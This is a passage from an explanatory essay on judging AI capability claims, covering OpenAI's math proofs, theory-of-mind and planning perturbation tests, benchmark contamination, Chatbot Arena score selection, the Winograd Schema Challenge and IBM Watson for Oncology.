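The February problems came from First Proof, a set of ten written by outside mathematicians, so people would have noticed if OpenAI had left out the hard ones. But OpenAI says its researchers tried the problems with successive versions of a model that was still in training, and sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy. The model solved two problems at first and, in OpenAI's estimation, at least three more later. Readers did not know how many attempts each solution had taken.

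OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented the ten results of the summer, which an unreleased model had produced. Willison (2026) put the cost of each solution at less than $2,000 and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If the rumour is true and each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent about $100,000 per solved problem.

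OpenAI's 6 October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts containing solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

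The model therefore reportedly made progress on about 9% of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those tried. The model had solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. These figures are remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left open.

Leech and colleagues also compared the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A success rate depends on the problems as well as the solver, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model had got worse. Comparing the two would require knowing how OpenAI chose each set of problems. The October release was also still partly selective, because OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. Outsiders therefore could not see how much guidance the other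 prompts contained.

### Why a checked proof needs no denominator

The equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 proves that 8,051 is not prime, even if the person who found it tried thousands of other pairs first. Similarly, a mathematical proof is valid if each step follows from the ones before, no matter how many other attempts failed.

OpenAI had translated many of its proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In one of them, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A reader can compare those nine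 lines with the claim and let the computer check the 199-page argument. OpenAI said that this result had not come from its standard procedure, so it may have taken far more computing than the others, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

Trying more problems makes it more likely that some of the published proofs are wrong, unless the check is close to perfect. If a reviewer accepts 1% of faulty proofs and a model writes ten of them, the reviewer will probably catch them all. If the model writes one for each of the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI reported no progress, about 36 will get through, and they will look just like the real solutions. The formula for repeated attempts applies here too, with p as the chance that a faulty proof passes.

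In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on the same construction. None of the three came with Lean code. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for mathematics at this level.

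According to the mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The computer checks only the statement in the code, which may not be the paper's main theorem. In a passage that theHigherGeometer quoted, Xena estimated that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the main result. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came "with Lean code" could easily assume that the computer had checked the whole conjecture.

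A mathematician deciding whether to give the model a new problem needs the success rate as well as the proofs. If each attempt has a 9% chance of progress and takes three hours of computing, they should expect to need about 32 hours per result, assuming failed attempts take as long as successful ones. They should also ask how closely their problem resembles the 4,000 that OpenAI chose. If OpenAI had published the same 372 results without the total, the checked proofs would have been just as sound, but the mathematician could not have made this estimate.

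## Answers that fail when the question is slightly changed

Even if readers know a system's success rate and number of attempts, one shortcut may have worked on every case. A pupil who notices that every problem in an exercise calls for multiplying two numbers can get full marks without reading the words. Researchers look for such shortcuts with perturbation tests. They change an example in a way that should either leave the right answer the same or change it predictably, then check whether the system's answers respond as expected.

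### Popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate"

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief tasks, which are stories about a character who is mistaken about something the child knows. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave such stories to language models.

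In one test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. The model has to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". The right word is "chocolate", and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from November 2022, gave it a probability of 99%.

Now suppose a tester changes the bag. If it is blue, Sam should still believe that it holds chocolate. If it is transparent, she should believe that it holds popcorn. The three answers together reveal more about a system's method than any one of them:

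| Original bag | Blue bag | Transparent bag | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | chocolate | popcorn | The system takes account of what Sam can see |
| chocolate | chocolate | chocolate | It repeats the label, or assumes that characters in such stories are always wrong |
| chocolate | popcorn | either | It depends on the exact wording, perhaps because it memorised the original |
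| popcorn | popcorn | popcorn | It reports what is in the bag, whatever Sam can see |

A system that always reports the bag's contents answers the transparent-bag question correctly by accident, so a tester has to keep the original question in the test. Even the pattern in the top row could come from a slightly better shortcut, such as repeating the label unless the word "transparent" appears. Testers therefore need to try several different changes that reverse the correct answer.

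Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-3.5 on a version of the task in which the bag was transparent. The model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

Ullman also found that an extra space, which should not have mattered, changed GPT-3.5's preferred answer. His second, indirect prompt was about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. For the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. With an extra space before one sentence of the story, it favoured "chocolate" by 53% to 39%. Ullman first reported the result with the stray space and later corrected his paper. When a model is this close to evenly split, one answer to one prompt is poor evidence either way.

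### Kosinski's forty stories

Kosinski's evidence was better than most demonstrations. Research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, half about containers with misleading labels and half about things that were moved while a character was away. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves too, and then John comes back. To solve a story, a model had to answer six prompts correctly, three about the original and three about a version with the two answers swapped. GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the stories, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-olds.

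The weakness was that the main character was mistaken in every story. Swapping "popcorn" and "chocolate" could not expose a model that just repeated the label, because the label was still the right answer. Ullman picked two of the stories and altered each in four ways, so that the character should no longer hold the false belief:

| Change to the story | Answer that no longer fits | GPT-3.5's probability for it |
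|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam what is in the bag | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | the first container | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of inside them | basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | basket | 97% |
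| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% |

A few of these items have a less clear right answer than the transparent bag. If Sam can't read, she has no way of knowing what the bag holds, so "popcorn" would be wrong too. But GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer eight times, whatever the character had seen or heard, as a model relying on a shortcut would.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets a hundred products like 3 × 7 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it should not get 99% for multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised a table. Kosinski replied in a revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, that Ullman had selected two tasks out of 40 and designed eight cases that the model failed. Such examples could not show how often the model failed in general.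 Ullman had also said that he was not listing every case he tried, so the total number of attempts was unknown, as it is with hand-picked successes.

Even so, eight sound failures are enough to refute the claim that GPT-3.5 reliably keeps track of what characters know.

In his revised paper, Kosinski measured how often models failed. For each story, he added three control versions in which the character should be right. In the popcorn story, for example, Sam looks inside, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her the truth. A model had to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski improved the wording of the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls, which put it below the average three-year-old. GPT-4, OpenAI's next main model, fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds.

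Under the new scoring, a model solved a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly. If mistakes were independent, a model that answered 90% of prompts correctly would solve only about 19% of the tasks (0.9¹⁶), and it would need to get about 98% of prompts right to solve 75%. GPT-3.5 could therefore have answered most prompts correctly and still solved only 20% of the tasks. But its mistakes were probably not independent, since a model that expects every character to be mistaken will fail mainly on the controls. Kosinski's original claim that GPT-3.5 performed like a nine-year-old was wrong, and the strongest evidence against it came from his own better test.

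### Why GPT-4 failed on transparent containers

Kosinski also suggested that GPT-3.5 might have failed on transparent containers because it did not understand transparency, in which case the failure would be little evidence about its theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this kind of explanation by adding one missing inference at a time. They used 14 stories like the one about popcorn, ran each 20 times, and asked the model to choose between the contents and the label.

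| Wording | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |

Guessing would score 50%, so at 20% GPT-4 was following the label consistently. Explaining transparency made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion, at least for GPT-4. The large improvement, to 90%, came when the story said outright that the character recognised the contents. Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did not infer this from her having looked. But saying that she recognises popcorn almost states her belief, so the 90% is weak evidence that GPT-4 could infer beliefs.

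These results also bear on *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Microsoft researchers reported their tests of GPT-4. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), the Microsoft team used tests inspired by the classic tasks and concluded that GPT-4 had "a very advanced theory of mind". That conclusion was premature, because a reader with a very advanced theory of mind would not score below chance on what someone believes about a transparent tub of ice cream. The wider claim in the Microsoft paper's title, about "sparks" of general intelligence, is too vague for any altered question to refute.

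Hu and colleagues think that much of the dispute comes from an unclear question. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it reaches them in the same way. They compare this to the mirror test, which an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own head when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still be good for children.

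They warn that changing a question can make it harder in ways unrelated to beliefs. For example, the new version might require picturing a scene. Their other warning is that companies can use published test items to update their models, so a model may later pass Ullman's eight stories without any change in its method.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, also proposed a transparent container as a test. They thought developers had probably trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, and argued that a model would reveal this training if it wrongly inferred a false belief. That goes too far, because a model could also learn the pattern from the many false-belief stories in ordinary text. But their suspicion weakens Kosinski's idea that the ability emerged spontaneously, since outsiders don't know what developers trained the models to do.

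Newer models do much better on the altered stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. They failed completely on only two of Ullman's modifications, the transparent containers (2A) and "on" instead of "in" (2B). In one such story someone moves a flower, and Claude's summary of its reasoning called the problem a "classic false belief task". That looks like matching a familiar pattern, but the paper argues that the reader has to visualise the scene to notice the difference. Adding a sentence saying that the character can see the flower, as Pi and colleagues did with their containers, would help to decide between these explanations.

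Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it reaches its answers. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, and found components that track when a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components responded to stories about out-of-date photographs, which involve no beliefs, and to a task without natural language. So the model was doing something more general than recalling stock stories, but this part of its method was not specific to minds. Such a mechanism would detect that the label doesn't match the popcorn, but the model would still have to work out which of the two Sam has seen.

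Kosinski's broader hypothesis was that language models would come to predict what people believe. If this concerns only the models' answers, he was right, but his evidence was weak. His 2023 results could not support the hypothesis, because a rule about labels would have produced most of them.

### Blocks that crave each other

McDermott's renaming test, described earlier, protects human readers from suggestive names. Researchers can also rename things to find out how much a language model depends on them. In 2022 a group at Arizona State University released PlanBench, a set of planning tests that includes 600 problems about rearranging three to five toy blocks. In a second set, Mystery Blocksworld, the problems are the same but every action and relation has an unrelated name. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the usual substitutes, which include "attack", "overcome",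 "planet" and "craves". A very small problem looks like this:

| | Ordinary names | Mystery names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a and b are on the table and clear; the hand is empty | planet a, planet b, province a, province b, harmony |
| Goal | a is on b | a craves b |
| Plan | pick up a, stack a on b | attack a, overcome a b |

The prompt gives the rules for each action, for example that one can attack an object only if "planet", "province" and "harmony" hold, so a solver has everything it needs. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported these scores when models received no worked example:

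| Model | Ordinary names | Mystery names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

An ordinary planning program called Fast Downward solved all the problems in both sets, in about a quarter of a second each.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the models could plan but had failed because they did not see that "craves" meant "is on". They gave GPT-4 the full translation back into ordinary names, and its score rose only to 10%. GPT-4's correct plans for ordinary blocks were therefore poor evidence that it could plan from stated rules, and it was premature to conclude from them that language models could plan.

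OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the earliest reasoning models, was a large improvement, but its score still fell by almost half with the mystery names. With random strings in place of words, it solved 37%. Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the prompt format for this test, so the further drop may not be due to the strings alone. With the ordinary names and 6 to 20 blocks, it solved 24% of 110 problems. They also made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model identified 27 of them as impossible and produced full plans for 54.

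These scores are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with as many as 477 blocks. They checked every plan with a separate program and ran each problem again with every name replaced by a random string.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
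| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, solved only 6% fewer problems when strings replaced the names. Recognising familiar puzzles doesn't seem to explain why the drop was so small. The model's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, including the blocks, from the rules alone, so it might have drawn on solutions from its training data for those. But it never recognised the other four kinds, and it solved seven fewer problems in each group of four with the strings. For the blocks, it often used the simple method mentioned earlier of putting everything on the table first.

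Changing the names in a planning problem still makes some models fail more often. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in block problems a few at a time, which left the shortest plans unchanged. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no names replaced to 40% with all of them replaced. It attempted a plan every time, but more of its plans contained badly formed or impossible actions.

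The title *LLMs Still Can't Plan* was accurate for the ordinary language models of 2024, and the perturbation test was good evidence for it. Valmeekam and colleagues did not present this as a permanent limit of language models, a claim that would have been wrong within about two years. They attributed the failures to "approximate retrieval" and treated o1 as a new kind of system that needed new tests. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a model could find any valid plan. Classical planners are still far better at finding the shortest one, and they use a tiny fraction of the computation that language models need.

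### Puzzles that grow

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple changed the size of puzzles instead of their wording. One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The same short procedure works for any number of disks, so a solver that has learned it should in principle be able to solve larger puzzles.

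"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with similar models that answered without reasoning at length first, giving both the same amount of computing power. The non-reasoning models did better on the simplest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed on the hardest puzzles, however much computing power they had.

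Critics found several faults with the design. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, and the rules limit who may be left with whom. If the scoring accepts only a valid list of crossings, every solver gets zero on an impossible version, even one that correctly says it can't be solved, so those failures are not evidence about reasoning.

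Another objection was that the models ran out of room to write their answers. In the Tower of Hanoi, ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested this objection on that puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. None of the answers reached the limit, so the cut-off was not the main cause of failure there. This does not completely settle the matter, because *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* observed that models wrote much less once a puzzle became too hard, and a model that stops a long list of moves early will never reach the limit.

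Occasional slips could also make a model's success rate collapse suddenly as the puzzle grows. Suppose a model knows the procedure and writes each move correctly 99.9% of the time. It will solve a seven-disk puzzle (127 moves) without a mistake about 88% of the time, a ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time, and a fifteen-disk puzzle almost never. On a graph this looks like a sharp limit to the model's reasoning, although its chance of getting the next move right has not changed. To distinguish slips from a failure to understand the procedure, a tester could show the model a position from the middle of a large puzzle and ask for one move.

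The Apple paper was right that those models failed on large puzzles, except for the river crossings that had no solution. But the conclusion in its title needed evidence about how the models worked, and failing to write out a very long answer is weak evidence of that. Later results make the limit look temporary. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, language models produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 block problems, five more than the best planning program solved with half an hour per problem.

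## Tests chosen by someone other than the author

In most of the cases so far, the people who chose the questions also hoped for a particular result. Winograd wanted SHRDLU to succeed, and Ullman was looking for failures. A referee can choose the questions instead. In the 1980s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) introduced referees into its speech recognition research, and much of machine learning later copied the arrangement.

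### The common task method

The arrangement grew out of a funding crisis. John Pierce, the Bell Labs engineer who had chaired ALPAC, thought little of research on machine translation or speech recognition. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho repeats the linguist Mark Liberman's account that Pierce considered translation research prone to "glamor and deceit". DARPA funded almost no speech recognition for about ten years from the mid-1970s. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, revived the funding in 1986 by promising that a neutral body would score every project on the same data.

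Liberman calls this the common task framework. Donoho lists its ingredients:

- a public set of training examples with the right answers attached
- competitors who all try to build a rule that predicts those answers
- a referee who scores each rule on test data that the competitors cannot see.

DARPA ran its first speech test of this kind in March 1987 and four more by October 1989, according to notes kept by the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the data. In outline, a round went like this:

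1. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a restricted subject, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words in the early tests.
2. The organisers gave the laboratories some of the recordings with written transcripts, and kept others back.
3. The laboratories trained and adjusted their programs on the recordings they had.
4. They then received the held-back recordings without transcripts, ran their programs and returned the printed text.
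5. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory, compared the text with the true transcripts and scored everyone in the same way.

The usual score is the word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words the speaker said. Suppose the speaker said "show all ships in the gulf" and a program printed "show tall ships in gulf now". The program put "tall" for "all", left out "the" and added "now", which makes three errors in six words, or 50%.

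Someone could also count "tall" for "all" as one missing word plus one extra word, which would make four errors. Laboratories could not choose whichever count suited them, because NIST's software lined up the two sentences in the way that gave the lowest total penalty, with 4 points for a wrong word and 3 for a missing or extra one. Treating "tall" as one wrong word gave 4 points and the alternative gave 6, so the software counted one error.

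Some speech researchers disliked being told what to do and then tested on it. But those who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and groups without DARPA money asked to join. As Donoho reports, Liberman found that error rates fell by a fixed percentage each year until they levelled off, mostly through many small improvements. An audience at a demonstration would not have noticed these, because a program whose error rate drops from 10% to 9% makes only two fewer mistakes in 200 words.

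DARPA extended the method to machine translation in the late 1980s, after IBM researchers had made progress using Canadian government documents in both English and French. A hidden test would have exposed the limits of the 1954 translation program at once, because Garvin's code for "Vladimir" did not help translate sentences he had not seen.

Donoho argues that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields where researchers applied the framework systematically. That doesn't prove the framework caused the success, because it suits tasks with plenty of data and answers that a computer can score, which may be easier for machine learning anyway. The hidden test data also usually came from the same source as the training data, so a good score on sentences read aloud about one subject was weak evidence that a system could handle people talking freely in a noisy room.

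### When the test gets into the training data

A hidden test works only until its questions become public. Researchers mostly test language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and usually publish the questions so that others can use them. Developers train the models on huge amounts of web text, which may include those questions and their answers. This overlap is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone meaning to cheat.

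Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and would get a share a of the others right. It will score:

c + (1 − c)a

A model that can solve 60% of such problems and has memorised a quarter of the answers scores 70%. A tester can detect this by writing new questions of the same kind, on which the model should get only 60%. The new questions have to be equally hard, or the gap between the two scores will partly reflect the difference in difficulty.

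Researchers have tested models on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring what Matters* that models did significantly worse on the new questions, and think the likely reason is contamination, meaning that the original questions were in the models' training data. They recommend that benchmark makers keep some questions private. They also suggest adding a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark and keep it out of their training data.

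A benchmark can become less useful even if no question leaks. When many teams try many methods and keep whatever raises the score, they end up with methods that suit those particular questions. Writing new questions for every round would prevent this, but it costs money and makes it harder to compare scores from year to year.

### Choosing the best of 27 models

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that began in 2023, has no fixed list of questions to leak. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each competitor a single number for skill. On Arena's scale, model A beats model B with probability:

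1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. A model with a 17-point lead wins about 52% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

Developers choose neither the prompts nor the judges on Chatbot Arena, but some could choose which score to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of the site's contests and 243 models. It found that certain companies had entered several unreleased versions of a model under other names, then published a score only for the version they released. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions on the main ranking and another 16 on the image ranking. Google tested 10 on the main ranking between January and March 2025.

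Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had models in the ranking. To find out how much private testing could help, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between its two entries. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

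Arena replied that the two scores for the identical model agreed within their margins of error, about 20 points either way. That is correct, but a developer who can discard low scores benefits from such errors. If a company entered 27 copies of one model with margins that wide, and the errors were independent, the best copy would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena's estimate is smaller, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A score based on more votes has less random error, which may explain much of the difference.

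Arena also said that the bias disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. The new votes do correct for luck, since they are fresh evidence about one model, but a company keeps the advantage it gets from trying 27 versions and releasing the one that Arena's visitors like best. Arena considers that advantage a good thing because it helps companies find their best model. It does no harm to someone who wants to know what Arena's visitors prefer, but a company that enters one version will tend to rank below an equally good company that enters 27.

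Arena said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. Willison was disappointed that Arena did not address the problem of choosing among many scores in its first public reply. For developers that tested more than ten versions at once, Arena did promise to mark the score as "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 new votes.

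Companies with many entries also see more of the visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

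Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. Their experiment is good evidence that a developer can raise a score this way without making the model better in general, but weaker evidence of how many places anyone gained in Arena's own ranking.

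### What the score measures

Even a secret, fresh and fully reported test may measure something other than the ability it is named after. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a score supports the claim people make from it. They developed the idea for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and "reasoning" in a language model raises the same problem.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. For each benchmark, the experts recorded the ability it was meant to measure, the task, the scoring rule and the claim its makers drew from the results. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

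| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Chose at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17% |
| Used statistical tests or margins of error to compare results | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas. Benchmarks for alignment often had this problem, since people disagree about what counts as "harmless".

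The source of a benchmark's questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a score on them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate, because usually only one expert judged each paper in full, and agreement was moderate on the 46 papers that two experts judged. A benchmark may also be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally valid for school mathematics, despite the probable contamination. They add that its makers should have analysed the kinds of mistakes models make, and they want people to be clearer when they treat its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

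### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to design a test that a machine could pass only by using common sense. He proposed it in 2010 and named it after Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern give a simpler example in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012): "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The machine has to say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

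Every question has a twin like this, and the tester picks one of the two at random, so a program that ignores the changed word will get about half the questions right, no better than guessing. The designers left out pairs that a program could solve from word associations, such as one about a racing car and a school bus in which the word "fast" gives the answer away. They described the result as "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large body of text would probably not help much. They argued that people need background knowledge to answer the questions and that a machine would need it too.

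The test looked very hard for a few years. At the only contest, in 2016, six programs attempted a preliminary round of pronoun questions. The best got 58%, so the organisers awarded no prizes, according to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* page. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. People score about 95%. These models had learned from large amounts of ordinary text and then from extra pronoun problems. The group behind the 90.1% result had collected about 44,000 of these problems from online workers.

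Kocijan, Davis and colleagues concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that the test had been easy to score but did not adequately test common sense. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped design it. The group acknowledged that Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

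They also described faults in the questions. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences gave the answer away through word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and something has to be "repaired", a word that people use far more often of roofs than of trees. Another group blamed the high scores on such clues, lenient scoring and leakage from the training text, and found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for all three. The questions also covered a narrow range of knowledge, since hardly any dealt with what one person knows about another's beliefs and few needed everyday knowledge of a craft such as knitting.

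Low scores had been misleading too. In 2018 language models did no better than guessing on a version of the pronoun test that asked whether one sentence followed from another. When researchers turned the same items back into pronoun questions, the models did much better, so part of the earlier failure came from the format.

Kocijan and colleagues doubted that success on these sentences was even progress towards common sense. They were right that a score of 90% could not establish such progress, since a model that had learned patterns specific to pronouns might score just as well. But later models, built by the same basic method on a larger scale, handle everyday requests far better than those of 2019. The challenge's designers could not tell from the scores whether a model had learned a trick or an early version of something more general.

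### Watson's move from quiz show to cancer care

In 2011 IBM's computer system Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the greatest players of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* The programme's own writers supplied the clues. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, AI experts considered Watson's win even more extraordinary than Deep Blue's 1997 chess win over Garry Kasparov. The result was strong evidence that Watson could answer quiz questions quickly and accurately. IBM then sold hospitals products under the same name.

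One of these, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments for cancer patients. IBM began training Watson for this work in 2012 with doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that the recommendations came entirely from people who told Watson how to treat patients with particular characteristics, not from anything it had discovered in medical data. Watson's quiz victory was therefore hardly evidence about this product, whose advice could be only as good as what the doctors had entered.

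In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained slides that IBM's deputy chief health officer for Watson had presented the year before. According to STAT's report, which is in the AI Incident Database, IBM's own specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In the slides, the officer largely blamed the training. IBM's engineers and the New York doctors had trained Watson on a small number of invented patients, and the advice for each type of cancer reflected the views of only a few specialists.

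Memorial Sloan Kettering answered that the errors had come up during testing and that no real patient had received the advice, according to Advisory Board (2018). It also defended the invented cases, telling STAT that old records don't always reflect the newest standards of care, as The Daily Dot reported. That is a good reason not to rely on old records alone, but doctors who invent patients tend to leave out combinations of illnesses that real patients have and the doctors haven't thought of. IBM called the criticism inaccurate and out of date, and told Fortune (2018) that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genetics products, which is evidence of sales but little evidence that the advice was sound.

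The result was more favourable in a January 2018 study, where Watson's recommendations matched those of one hospital's panel of cancer specialists in more than 90% of treatment decisions for breast cancer. Agreement could be high simply because many patients need a standard treatment. To find out whether Watson improved care, a hospital would have had to compare patients whose doctors used it with similar patients whose doctors did not.

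The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had already dropped a separate Watson project after spending $62 million, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*. IBM had also spent about $4 billion buying companies that held health data. By 2018 more than a dozen partners and customers had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, the trade magazine MM+M reports. The health division had nearly $1 billion in revenue but no profit, and in 2022 IBM sold its health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

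## Demonstrations that were borne out, and failures that did not last

Writers now often cite Watson, along with SHRDLU and the 1954 translation program, as a warning about AI demonstrations. But these cases were often chosen because they ended badly, so anyone who concludes from them that impressive demonstrations usually come to nothing is also arguing from hand-picked examples.

### Why famous cases give no failure rate

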